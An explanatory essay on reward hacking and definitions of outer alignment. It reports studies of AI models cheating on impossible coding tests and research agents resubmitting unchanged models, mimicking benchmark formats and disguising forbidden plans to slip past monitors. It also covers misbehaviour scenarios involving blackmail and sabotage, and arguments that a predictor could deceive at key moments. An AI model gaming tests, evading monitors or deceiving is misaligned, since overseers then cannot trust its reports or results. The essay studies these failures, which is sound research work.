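| An option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
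| The same option | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts, with feedback on failed tests | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Prompts mattered less on the larger projects. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on SWE-bench even with a strict prompt, and 66% with a looser one. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks because they had no failing tests to work from. Monitors based on language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the programs are longer and more complicated.

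These figures measure how often models cheat on impossible tasks, where the only alternative is to fail. They don't measure the share of passing answers on ordinary tasks that are fake, because ordinary tasks also have an honest solution. A model that cheats on half of all impossible tasks might seldom cheat on tasks it can do. The figures are more relevant to tasks that are possible but too hard for the model, because there too it may find a loophole before it finds a solution.

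Later models have done somewhat better on similar evaluations. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tested the model on its own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time, or 3.8% when told not to. The same instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more on these tasks, raising its rate from 24.0% to 31.6%. Because Anthropic's problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, we can compare these two models with each other but not with GPT-5.

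### Code that passes but that nobody would use

A program can also pass its tests without any trick and still not be what the designers want. Maintainers of a shared software project want changes that fix the fault, break nothing else, and leave the code easy to read. Tests measure fairly well whether a change fixes the fault, but they hardly measure whether the code is easy to read.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and to merge it is to accept it. METR paid four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Nearly all of the changes had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change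 and, if not, why.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, a model's changes pass the tests on roughly 58 out of 100 issues, and the maintainers would merge about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34, which shrinks the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

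Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the fault, even though they had passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. The tests therefore err mostly by passing changes they should reject, which is less safe than rejecting valid ones.

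An earlier METR study compared test results with code review by METR staff on 18 much larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its changes was ready to merge. The human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The two results are hard to compare directly because the earlier study tested only one model and used METR staff as reviewers. Those reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code.

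METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. The study does show that scores on these tests overstated how much of the work was ready to use. It also shows why developers keep using the tests. Review by expert maintainers is a better measure, but it takes up their time, and even they disagree with their projects' past decisions about a third of the time.

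### AI researchers that cheat on safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the objective was a measure of good behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. Each agent had to find a training method that would reduce one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deceiving people or flattering them. The agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

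The designers wanted methods that reduce a fault in general, but could measure it only on three to five benchmarks at a time. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half of the gap. The objective was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of one third but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not win by exploiting one weak benchmark and ignoring the others.

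Chen and colleagues added several other safeguards. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions. A separate evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Before each run, a monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The operating system prevented the agents from accessing one further benchmark, which the researchers used to check whether improvements carried over.

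After the runs, another monitor read through the agents' actions and written thinking, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, which the researchers excluded. The kinds overlap, so the counts add up to more than 39:

- In 26 runs, the agent submitted an unchanged model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
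- In 10 runs, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and tried to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8 runs, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Resubmitting works because the scores contain random error. If each score is the model's true quality plus normally distributed noise, the best of five scores for an unchanged model will average about 1.2 standard deviations of that noise above its true quality. Only one cheating run reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the attempts to copy formats or mislead the reviewer reached the top three.

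Honest runs have a milder form of the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the winning score for each fault is the best of roughly 150, so it is probably too high even if nobody cheated. This is a real example of Wentworth's argument about BigCo, since choosing the highest score favours lucky methods whatever the agents intend.

The hidden benchmark checks for both problems. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark, and most of the improvements also appeared in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. So the safeguards largely worked here, although the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor could recognise. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the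 scoring or overfit the hidden data.

### A better score and the same behaviour elsewhere

A safety score can become misleading even if no agent cheats. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models: in some fictional scenarios, a model working on its own would do something seriously wrong to reach its goal. The test used three such scenarios, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score was the share of runs in which it did so. The researchers wanted a model that behaves well in general, and saw the scenarios as a sample of a much broader problem.

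The first attempted fix was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, with responses in which the assistant does nothing wrong. This cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations, did not show a matching improvement. The test accurately showed that the model had almost stopped misbehaving in scenarios of this kind. Before the training, that result would have been some evidence about how the model behaved elsewhere, but it was much weaker evidence afterwards because the training had directly changed what the test measured.

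A different kind of training did better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act, but training on them produced the same improvement on it with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

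The audits are themselves a test, and the researchers used an older version of them for this comparison. But there is also some evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

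### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Section 1 gave theorem-proving as a task with a faithful test, as long as somebody has stated the theorem precisely. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. But the computer checks the proof only against the statement in Lean, which may differ from the one the mathematician has in mind. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work with formal proofs, also notes that a checker's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the formal statement captures the informal one.

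The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that is easy to miss. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts that statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

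That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the search fails. A mistake that makes a problem easier is worse, because a proof of the easier version may pass. Something like this happened in November 2025 with number 124 in a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean statement by itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, explained in a discussion among Lean users that Erdős had posed two versions (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025). Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one in the original paper.

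The two versions look similar. Both use sequences of powers, such as the powers of 3, 4 and 7, each starting from 1 (three 1s, then 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on). In the easier version, the question is whether we can make every whole number by adding up some of these, using each one at most once. In the harder version, someone first removes the beginning of each sequence, and the question is whether only finitely many numbers then become impossible to make. Removing the 1s, for example, makes 1, 2 and 5 impossible. Bloom thought that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind all along and miswritten it later, though he called this pure speculation.

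Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system from Google DeepMind on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and mathematicians graded 200 that had looked promising. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. A perfect proof checker would have accepted all 63, even though about four in five did not address the intended problem.

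Most of the 50 misses came from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given the system the definitions that Bloom's website uses. That would be easy to fix. The error in Problem 75 was harder to catch. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, and the system solved it correctly as written, but outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated it. Feng and colleagues had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but they spent longer finding out whether a problem had already been solved and whether the system's solution answered the intended question.

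People can sometimes fix a problem's statement after a proof exposes a fault in it. Erdős Problem #728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first AI proof settled a version that Erdős may not have intended. Mathematicians on the problem's forum worked out what he had probably meant, and a second run then solved that version.

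Repairs of this kind are routine in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean led by Google DeepMind. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements. At least 83% were translation errors, where the original text was accurate and explicit but the Lean version did not match it. The maintainers run automated provers across the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of what they find this way is misstated problems. They also write small test statements whose answers are well known. If a new definition of a prime number made 9 prime, a test would expose the error before anyone used the definition in a conjecture.

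Writing the statements in advance also prevents a solver from changing the question to fit its answer. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed that it disproved the statement of the conjecture already in the collection.

Statements that come with a new proof need more care. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, some of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

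An expert can usually read the statement quickly, but not always. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false and a proof impossible. The Erdős problems lack this protection, because a mistake in the statement often makes the proof easier.

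## When does an objective count as aligned?

People discovered the failures in section 3 by finding bad solutions that scored well. Calling an objective aligned means claiming that no such solution exists, and researchers have struggled to state that claim precisely. Two objectives are useful for comparing their attempts: the number of paperclips an AI makes, and the text-prediction loss that section 1 described for pre-training.

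### An exact match

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term "outer alignment", later summarised its definition as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Some authors still define it about this loosely. The 2025 survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* describes outer alignment as alignment between the base objective and human values.

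Hubinger pointed out in early 2020 that this leaves open what it means for a function to be "aligned" with a goal. On the strictest reading, the two have to match exactly. If X measures how well things go by the designers' standards and L is the loss, an exact match means that

L = b − aX

for some constants a and b, with a greater than zero. The constants change only the units and the zero point, and the minus sign is there because training pushes a loss down. Hubinger called this "a pretty high bar" and thought it nearly impossible to meet.

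It also excludes objectives that seem good enough. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants as few dirty floor tiles as possible on average, and the loss is the square of the number of dirty tiles. A robot that always leaves 3 tiles dirty has a loss of 9. A robot that leaves none half the time and 5 the other half averages 2.5 dirty tiles, so the owner prefers it, but its average loss is 12.5. The loss ranks these robots in the wrong order, so no choice of a and b gives an exact match. Yet a robot that never leaves a dirty tile is the best possible by either standard.

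### Aligned at the optimum

Hubinger therefore proposed comparing the loss with the goal only at the best possible score. Treat a model M as a function from inputs to outputs, and write min L for the lowest loss that any model reaches. The loss L is outer aligned at optimum if

for every model M, if L(M) = min L, then M is trying to do what we want

This is the "for all" condition from section 2, with a perfect score as the pass mark. The squared loss meets it, as long as the robot cannot also reach zero loss by ripping up the floor.

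One commenter asked why the definition needs the word "trying", since a perfect model would surely succeed. Hubinger wanted the definition to cover objectives such as imitating people. A perfect imitator copies people's honest mistakes, and he did not want to call it misaligned for that.

He also had to explain why anyone should judge a loss function by itself, when a trained model's safety depends on its architecture and the biases of its training too. He answered that objectives tend to outlast architectures. Researchers still train models to classify images correctly, but they have long since replaced the simple networks they first used. A good loss function could likewise stay useful as architectures change.

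No practical training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger considered behaviour at that point important because of Goodhart's law. As developers optimise harder, low loss can stop going along with good behaviour. If the loss is aligned at optimum, a model that reaches the lowest possible loss must behave well. He thought this condition almost entirely rules out failures in which the link between loss and behaviour breaks down at extreme scores, and failures in which a better score never caused better results, as with the robot's bleach. He did not regard the condition as a guarantee, because a model could still go wrong on the way to the optimum, for instance by deceiving its trainers.

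Even when the objective is exactly right, a model's behavior short of the optimum can matter. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a neural network to diagnose chest X-rays, on the assumption that cases of pneumonia should count 99 times as much as other cases. The obvious method puts the factor of 99 into the loss. The other trains with an ordinary loss and adjusts the network's probabilities for it afterwards. If the network learned perfectly, the two methods would do equally well.

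In practice, the ordinary loss won by the weighted standard itself. Over five runs of each method, the average weighted loss was 0.749 with the later adjustment and 0.805 with the weighting built in, a difference of 7%. The worst run with the later adjustment beat the best run without it. Autor and colleagues explain this by what the weighted loss rewards. If an X-ray gives pneumonia a true probability of q, the weighted loss is lowest when the network reports

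99q / (99q + 1 − q)

That is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. The two patients get almost the same report, so the network gains little by learning to tell them apart.

The effect on the diagnoses themselves was smaller. Their measured usefulness rose by 6% for pneumonia and did not change for two of the other three conditions. The experiment also used narrow classifiers, which cannot scheme or seize resources. Still, it shows that the objective that best expresses a goal may not be the best one to train on. Autor and colleagues therefore say that a loss achieves external alignment if training on it, and then making the best use of the resulting predictions, gives people the highest expected utility. By this definition, whether a loss is aligned can depend on the training method.

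### From a good objective to good behaviour

"Trying to do what we want" is vague, and the definition above does not mention data. Hubinger addressed both points in November 2020, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. In this version, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. He builds up to that last term in steps:

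- An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- An agent's behavioural objective is the goal that its behaviour appears to pursue. Ideally, an observer would work it out from unlimited data.
- An agent is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would be impact aligned.

Two more terms describe what happens in new situations. A model has objective robustness if the goal it appears to pursue still agrees with the objective of its training, and capability robustness if it still pursues that goal well. Hubinger then links the terms in a chain:

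inner alignment ⇒ objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness ⇒ intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

Suppose a robot with a good reward has learned to aim for a clean office, but in a new building it mistakes a computer for a dirty cupboard and hoses it down. The robot is intent aligned, because pursuing a clean office perfectly would have spared the computer, but it isn't impact aligned, because its skills failed in the new building. The robot in section 1 that hunts for white paper fails at an earlier step, because its apparent goal no longer matches its reward.

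The implications hold in only one direction. A robot that works by reflex can be objective robust, and so intent aligned, even though inner alignment in the strict sense does not apply to it.

A later reviewer of the post found the definitions confusing and wished for some mathematics. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher is intent aligned but causes a catastrophe, so by the last implication he must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense he does. Hubinger could answer that a sufficiently capable researcher would have foreseen the danger. But if "capable" means never making a catastrophic mistake, the implication is true by definition and not very informative.

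### Harm that the answers do not show

A commenter called Ofer argued that hardly any loss function could be outer aligned at optimum. For any model M with the lowest possible loss, one can imagine a model M′ that gives the same output for every input but first breaks into the operating system of the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the output, M′ also has the lowest possible loss even though it is harmful, so the loss is not aligned. Ofer later allowed that the argument might not apply to a loss that depended on something besides the model's output.

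Hubinger replied that he would count every channel between the model and the world as an input or an output. Breaking into the operating system is then an output, so a loss function can penalise it. Outer alignment is possible under this definition, but the usual loss functions are still not outer aligned. The text-prediction loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to words, so M′ still gets a perfect score. Ofer also mentioned "mind crimes", meaning the mistreatment of minds that a program simulates. That harm happens inside the computation and need not affect any output.

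A model can tamper with its own score, like the program in section 3 that deleted the files of correct answers. Hubinger calls this a failure of outer alignment because he regards the ways of hacking a loss as part of its specification. In the exchange *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, he assigns the loss function and the environment to outer alignment, and the architecture, inductive biases and optimisation procedure to inner alignment. On this view, an objective can be misaligned even if its formula is faultless, for example when the answer files are left where a program can delete them.

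### Memorised answers

Nobody has infinite data, so Hubinger added a footnote to the November definition explaining that perfect training and infinite data mean the model has the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. A commenter objected that this is a finite number of points, so a model could get a perfect score by memorising the answers. The commenter suggested requiring the best answer on every point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger declined because that condition is harder to define and stronger than he needs. He said it is enough for the model to give the best answer to every input it actually receives, including after training.

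Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations in training and another 1,000 in deployment, out of billions of possible ones. A table of only the 1,000 training answers is no problem for Hubinger's definition, since it fails as soon as the robot is deployed. A table that happens to contain all 2,000 answers gets a perfect score and never does any harm, but another commenter doubted that it would be intent aligned. If it is not, every objective has a perfect scorer that is not intent aligned, so no objective is outer aligned.

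Hubinger could call the table intent aligned because it behaves faultlessly. But the definition requires an observer to infer the table's goal from unlimited data, which would include situations where the table has no answer. The definition therefore uses a finite record to pick out the optimal models and an infinite one to identify their goals.

### Objectives without a distribution

John Wentworth argued in a comment on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that an objective has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the situations it applies to. If engineers training a classifier on pictures labelled "true" or "false" swap the two labels inside the loss function, they have chosen the wrong objective. If they swap the labels in the data instead, they get exactly the same result. Wentworth concludes that a bad objective can't be distinguished from bad data, so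 outer alignment has to cover both. In his view, once both are right, the best-scoring model is good, and inner alignment only has to address a search that fails to find it.

Demski was not persuaded, because engineers seldom have a complete objective to optimise. They want a model that does well on unseen data, but they cannot calculate how well it will do. They therefore use the training data as a proxy, add penalties for complexity, and sometimes stop training early. When they do stop early, the model scores worse on the training data but is often better, so a definition based on the best score describes a model they are deliberately avoiding. Demski would rather treat the way a system fills in missing information as a matter for inner alignment. He noted that everyone seemed to agree that this part of the problem needs solving, and disagreed only about what to call it.

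Text prediction shows how much can depend on the missing distribution. In *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained to do. Its objective might be to predict the next word of any text, of typical internet text from 2019, or of a passage drawn at random from its training data. The last option fits the training best, but it doesn't score predictions on prompts outside that data. GPT-3 could then never do badly on a new prompt by that objective, so a failure of inner alignment would be impossible by definition.

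One reply accepted that there is no fact about what the training signal is outside the data, only about what it would have been. Another called this the wrong question and suggested asking instead for a "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers want and why their training should produce it.

Alex Turner prefers this approach too. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, he considers the claim that somebody has found a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. This could mean that a model can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that good novels get the lowest loss in some mathematical idealisation, or that training with this loss actually produces a model that writes good novels when asked. Hubinger's definitions resemble the second reading, and external alignment resembles the third. A commenter defended a more modest use of the idea,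 arguing that it helps to ask whether bad behaviour gets a high loss, because training tends to correct behaviour that does.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the distribution part of the definition and drop the demand for a perfect score. Each of the many requirements described in section 1 becomes a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where ℓ is a loss function, D is a distribution of situations, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. If T is a distribution over such requirements, the aim is to find a system h that makes this probability small:

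P( average of ℓ(h, x) for x drawn from D > τ ), with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

This is the chance that h violates a requirement picked at random. Developers can train on some requirements and test on others to see whether good behaviour carries over. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many requirements they need, using a version of this measure that squares the size of each violation and puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1. With their simpler method, estimating the gap between the training requirements and the rest to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 3,506 fresh requirements. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 350,000, far more than anybody would write by hand.

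The guarantee also covers only requirements that could come from T. If nobody thought to include a privacy requirement, for example, a system could pass every test and still publish its users' letters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture our intentions remains an open problem.

### Is a perfect predictor safe?

Hubinger doubted that a model that predicted text perfectly would be harmless. His doubt rests on the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the method gives every possible program a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length, so short programs dominate. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next digit by comparing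 the totals for 01010 and 01011.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign. Some short programs might describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that people elsewhere rely on the prior to make decisions. They could then make their program's output correct until an important decision came up, and false then.

Suppose an honest program is 510 bits long, a program controlled by such beings is 500 bits long, and both have made 999 correct predictions. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, so it effectively decides the thousandth prediction.

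In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger applied this argument to "microscope AI", a plan to train a predictive model and then study what it has learned. He concluded that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, if outer alignment concerns behaviour at the lowest loss, but noted that the argument depends on a limit nobody can compute and that practical approximations to it might be completely fine.

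Lukas Finnveden disagreed in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He pointed out that Hubinger considered imitation a good candidate for outer alignment, but imitating a person amounts to predicting what the person will do. If prediction is not outer aligned, imitation should not be either. Finnveden then relied on Hubinger's footnote, which requires the lowest loss on every data point that the model ever encounters. The program that lies on the thousandth question gets that question wrong, so it does not have the lowest loss. A model that answers every question correctly cannot alter its answers to manipulate anyone, because any change would make an answer wrong.

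Hubinger and Finnveden disagree about the meaning of "perfect". Hubinger meant the best possible reasoning from the evidence so far, while Finnveden meant being right. Finnveden's reading fits the November definition better, but the danger remains because nobody can tell the honest program from the other one after 999 correct answers. Finnveden counts this as an inner alignment problem.

He also makes an exception for predictions that affect what they predict. If people act on a model's forecasts, the model might get its lowest loss from forecasts that lead them to make the world more predictable, and he gives a world in which everyone is dead as an example of a predictable one.

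Rohin Shah agreed with Finnveden about the universal prior but had a different objection to the definition. An image classifier might count as outer aligned at optimum because it can only label pictures. Shah thought that if the loss function were changed to swap the labels for cats and dogs, and the new loss still counted as aligned, the term would have lost its meaning. Finnveden was inclined to call the new classifier aligned but less useful, though he could see why someone might not want to use the word "alignment" here. In his view, an objective can be aligned because its best models are harmless, even if they don't do what anyone wanted.

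Researchers still disagree about whether the universal prior is malign. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gave some credence to the argument that it is, but kept many reservations. One commenter defended the prior by pointing to a proof that its total prediction error is limited. Another replied that a program could stay well within that limit and still choose when to make its few deliberate mistakes, since one in a thousand answers barely changes the total.

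### Paperclips and prediction compared

Hubinger judged that maximising paperclips is not an aligned objective, even with infinite data. The best possible paperclip maker would use up things that people need, so better training makes the problem worse. Verdicts on text prediction vary much more. In the table, Hubinger's and Finnveden's verdicts are their own, and the others follow from applying each definition to the two objectives.

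| Definition | Making as many paperclips as possible | Predicting text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the goal | Not aligned, unless paperclips are all we want | Not aligned, unless accurate prediction is all we want |
| Outer aligned at optimum (early 2020) | Not aligned | Probably not aligned, according to Hubinger, because the universal prior may be malign |
| Perfect training and infinite data (November 2020) | Not aligned, according to Hubinger | Aligned, according to Finnveden, if the predictions do not affect the answers and we ignore side effects |
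| External alignment (Autor and colleagues) | Not aligned | Depends on the training method and on what people use the predictions for |
| Objective and data together (Wentworth) | Not aligned, whatever the data count as a paperclip | No verdict until somebody specifies the text |
| Many requirements (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | Not aligned, if some requirements protect other things we value | At most one requirement among many |

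## How is the problem stated with utility functions and rankings of possible worlds?

We can also state the problem in terms of the worlds a system might bring about, rather than the scores its models reach. People prefer some possible worlds to others, and a full set of such preferences ranks the worlds from best to worst. Outer alignment then means giving the system a ranking that agrees with ours.

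### From a ranking to numbers

A ≽ B means that world A is at least as good as world B. A ranking is complete if A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every two worlds. If both hold, the person ranking them is indifferent, which is different from having no view. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana, whereas justice and mercy may not be comparable at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as a reward rules out incomparable values. A ranking is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

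With finitely many worlds, these two conditions are enough to turn a ranking into a utility function. Each world's utility can be the number of worlds it is at least as good as, including itself. If there are three worlds, with A better than B and B better than C, then C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3. A better world always gets a higher number because, by transitivity, its count includes every world in the worse one's count, plus itself, which the worse one's count leaves out.

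Only the order of these numbers matters, so a utility of 7 means nothing by itself. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 express the same ranking as 1,000, 2 and −7. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this to language, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Likewise, two utility functions mean the same thing if they give the same preferences.

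No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. The differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that a reward model may be unable to fit the pooled preferences of many people. Suppose one person ranks the worlds A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Section 6 discusses whether even one person's wants form a ranking.

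### A fifth world comes within reach

Suppose a company scores its cleaning robot by the average number of dirty floor tiles over the next year, where lower is better. The table compares this proxy with the company's own ranking of five possible worlds.

| World | What the robot does | Company's ranking | Average dirty tiles | Proxy's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleans every room each night | 1st | 2 | 2nd |
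| B | Cleans every room except the storeroom | 2nd | 10 | 4th |
| C | Stays on its charger | 3rd | 60 | 5th |
| D | Scrubs so hard that it ruins the floors | 4th | 4 | 3rd |
| E | Locks everyone out for good, and the company closes | 5th | 0 | 1st |

At first the robot has no control over the doors, so it can only bring about A, B, C or D. Both rankings put A first among these, so the robot cleans every room each night. Then the company connects it to the new electronic locks, and it can also bring about E. A robot that follows the proxy now switches from A, the company's favourite world, to E, its least favourite. The robot's objective and its skill at pursuing it have not changed.

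The robot's good record did not reveal the problem, because choosing A every night shows only that the proxy ranks A above B, C and D. The company might have noticed it earlier if the robot had lost an option instead of gaining one. For example, if a flat battery had ruled out A, the robot would have chosen D over B and ruined the floors.

Let R be the set of worlds within the robot's reach. The robot picks the world in R ranked highest by the proxy. If neither ranking has ties, the robot picks the company's favourite world in every possible R only if the two rankings are identical, since R might consist of any two worlds. Requiring identical rankings is stricter than requiring alignment at the optimum, which concerns only the top of the ranking.

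Bowling and colleagues similarly separate goals from circumstances. They define a goal as a preference over possible histories, with no reference to the environment. The environment only limits which histories can happen. A company that follows this approach has to decide where E belongs before anyone installs the locks. In practice, the company doesn't need identical rankings, because the robot will never face most of the possible choices. Section 7 covers how much disagreement is harmless.

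### When the outcome is uncertain

So far the robot has known which world each choice leads to. Now suppose it can choose between B for certain and a software update that has a 90% chance of leading to A and a 10% chance of leading to E. Consider two utility functions that both rank the worlds exactly as the company does:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
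| First function | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 |
| Second function | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1,000 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −96.4 |

A robot that maximises the average of the first function installs the update, since 3.6 is more than 3. A robot that uses the second function chooses B. The first robot accepts up to a 25% risk of E to get A instead of B, while the second accepts only about 0.1%. A system can therefore rank every world as we do and still take risks we would refuse.

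In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such averages can represent a person's preferences. They considered lotteries, each of which gives some probability to every outcome. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate their four axioms, which in plain words are:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
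- **Transitivity:** if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers one lottery to another, they still do after someone mixes the same chance of the same third lottery into both.
- **Continuity:** if B is between A and E in the ranking, some mixture of A and E is exactly as good as B.

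A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility and is indifferent when the averages are equal. We can find the utilities by setting A to 1 and E to 0, then asking what chance of A would make the person indifferent between B and a lottery over A and E. That chance is B's utility, which is 0.75 for the first function above and about 0.999 for the second.

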